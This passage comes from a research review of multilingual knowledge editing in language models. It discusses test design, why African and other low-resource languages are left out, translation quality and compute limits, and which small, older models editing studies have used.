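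Phan and Nguyen did not edit any models, but their questions would suit an editing test. The correct answers come from official documents, and the places that the reform did not affect could be used to measure locality. The test would also be harder than most, because the reform changed thousands of connected facts at once.

Their results show that a reliability test with only one phrasing can miss a new fact that a model has, because the model may still answer with the old one. At least 20 of the 67 models they examined knew about the reform, yet 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

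Prompt-based editing may also fail. When the prompt contained both an old and a new passage, small models that did not know about the reform gave the outdated answer 14% to 30% of the time.

For African languages, the closest study to model editing examines a model's internal states but does not edit its facts. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, used Gemma 4 31B and 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks, with translations into nine African languages, Quechua, Danish and Finnish. They trained a simple classifier to identify an English sentence's topic from the model's internal states, then applied it to the translations. Guessing among the four topics would score 25%. These are the scores at layer 19, one of the 12 layers they sampled, for names the classifier had not seen in training.

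| Language | Script | Correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | Latin | 71% |
| Swahili | Latin | 61% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 54% |
| Quechua | Latin | 51% |
| Hausa | Latin | 44% |
| Zulu | Latin | 40% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 26% |

If edits follow the same pattern, an English edit has a better chance of working in Swahili or Amharic than in Yoruba. Amharic's place in the table is also a reason not to treat script as decisive. But edits may not follow this pattern, because the classifier uses an average over the whole sentence, while ROME depends on the state at the last token of the subject's name. The low Yoruba score may also partly reflect poor translation, since Gemini 3 Pro translated the sentences and Said and Shock report no independent human check.

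Questions about local culture already exist in some of the missing languages. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, includes questions in Amharic about Ethiopia, in Hausa about Nigeria and in Assamese about Assam. Researchers could choose subjects for edits from such questions instead of from English material.

### How languages come to be left out

Languages are often left out without a deliberate decision, because researchers take their language lists from existing datasets. Nie and colleagues took theirs from mLAMA and a related set, and Green and colleagues started from the 50 languages of XTREME-R. Neither list included Hausa or Amharic.

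A lack of translation support explains only some of the omissions. Green and colleagues dropped Wolof because Google Translate did not support it, but this does not explain the omission of Hausa and Amharic, which Google Translate has supported for years.

Translation quality is a more serious obstacle. Azime and colleagues compare published scores on chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's spelling and wording match a reference translation. GPT-4o, the model that translated BMIKE-53, averaged 46.2 in one direction and 32.0 in the other for African languages, compared with 66.2 and 56.9 for western, northern and southern European languages. Khandelwal and colleagues and CLICKER both cite unreliable translation as the reason for leaving out low-resource languages.

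The databases that supply names and facts also have gaps. *Multilingual Knowledge Graphs and Low-Resource Languages* (Kaffee, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) reviewed databases such as Wikidata and BabelNet. Most entries in such databases on the web have a name in only one language, although Wikidata does better than most. BabelEdits accepts a subject only if it has a name in all 60 languages, so including a poorly covered language would shrink the set for all the others. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* used a looser rule and kept facts with names in at least eight of its 13 languages.

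Some English words have no single-word equivalent in other languages. Kaffee and colleagues give the example of "pet", which in isiZulu is a phrase meaning "an animal that is of the home". This makes datasets such as CounterFact, whose answers are single English words, harder to translate.

Computing time limits how many languages a team can test, especially if the team also makes edits in each. Green and colleagues estimate that their editing experiments took about 2,250 hours on a graphics processor. They edited in 11 languages and tested every edit in all 11, which gives 121 pairs. Using all 60 languages would give 3,600 pairs, about 30 times as many. BMIKE-53 covered 52 test languages with less computing time (four processors for 72 hours) because all its edits were in English and the weights stayed fixed.

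Cost is a weaker excuse for studying no African languages at all. The whole Said and Shock project cost about $1,000, though it measured internal states, which takes less computing than making thousands of edits.

Which languages get human checks depends heavily on who is available. For BabelEdits, four authors judged translations in their own native languages, and two colleagues added Spanish and Russian after reviewers commented on the paper. Croatian, with a few million speakers, therefore has a human check that Indonesian and Persian lack. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* did better by having professional translators or native speakers refine its sentence patterns in all 13 languages, which is why Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Hebrew are so high in the first table.

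The last obstacle is that a model may know too little in a language for some tests to work. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* edited only facts that the model already knew. Four models with 7 billion parameters answered 27.6% of the questions correctly in their best language, but averaged 11.8% across all 13 languages. The researchers still found 500 known facts per language, starting from about 35,000, but they might not have found enough in Burmese or Yoruba.

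Some tests are still possible despite this obstacle, because a researcher can insert an invented fact whether or not the model knew the true one. Locality is harder to assess, because a model that already gets the unrelated questions wrong has few correct answers that an edit could disrupt.

### Small and ageing models

The next table lists the main multilingual models whose weights or internal states researchers have edited.

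| Released | Models | Parameters | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa | under 1 billion | LiME, MPN, true-or-false edits in six languages |
| 2022 | mGPT, BLOOM | 0.56 to 7 billion | MEMLA, *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* |
| 2023 | Llama 2, Baichuan2, Mistral-7B | 7 billion | Bi-ZsRE, *Breaking Boundaries* |
| 2023 | Jais | 13 billion | Arabic multi-step questions |
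| 2024 | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | 7 to 9 billion | LU-LAFNs, BabelEdits, merged edits in 12 languages |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 | 4 billion | the study of Hindi and Urdu by Verma and colleagues |

Jais is the largest, at 13 billion parameters. Researchers have applied prompt-based methods to larger commercial models, but not recent ones. Ali and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. New studies still use older models. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, from May 2026, used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024.

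Part of the reason is practical. Green and colleagues chose small models to reduce computation. They add that work aimed at the most accurate edited model might need larger multilingual models.

Results can vary greatly between models. Nie and colleagues tested the same kinds of prompt on three more models and averaged the scores over a dozen languages. With eight matching examples, the F1 score for reliability on zsRE was 33.8 for Bloomz-7B, 63.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 73.5 for Ministral-8B.

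Results from old models are probably most misleading for the least-studied languages. Azime and colleagues report average scores over seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models edited with BabelEdits, scored 39.6, compared with 70.0 in English. The larger Gemma 2 27B scored 43.5, and Gemma 3 27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 52.6. GPT-4.1 scored 67.0. An edit that fails in Yoruba or Burmese on a small model from 2024 may fail only because the model can barely write the language, and repeating the edit on a current model could give a different result.
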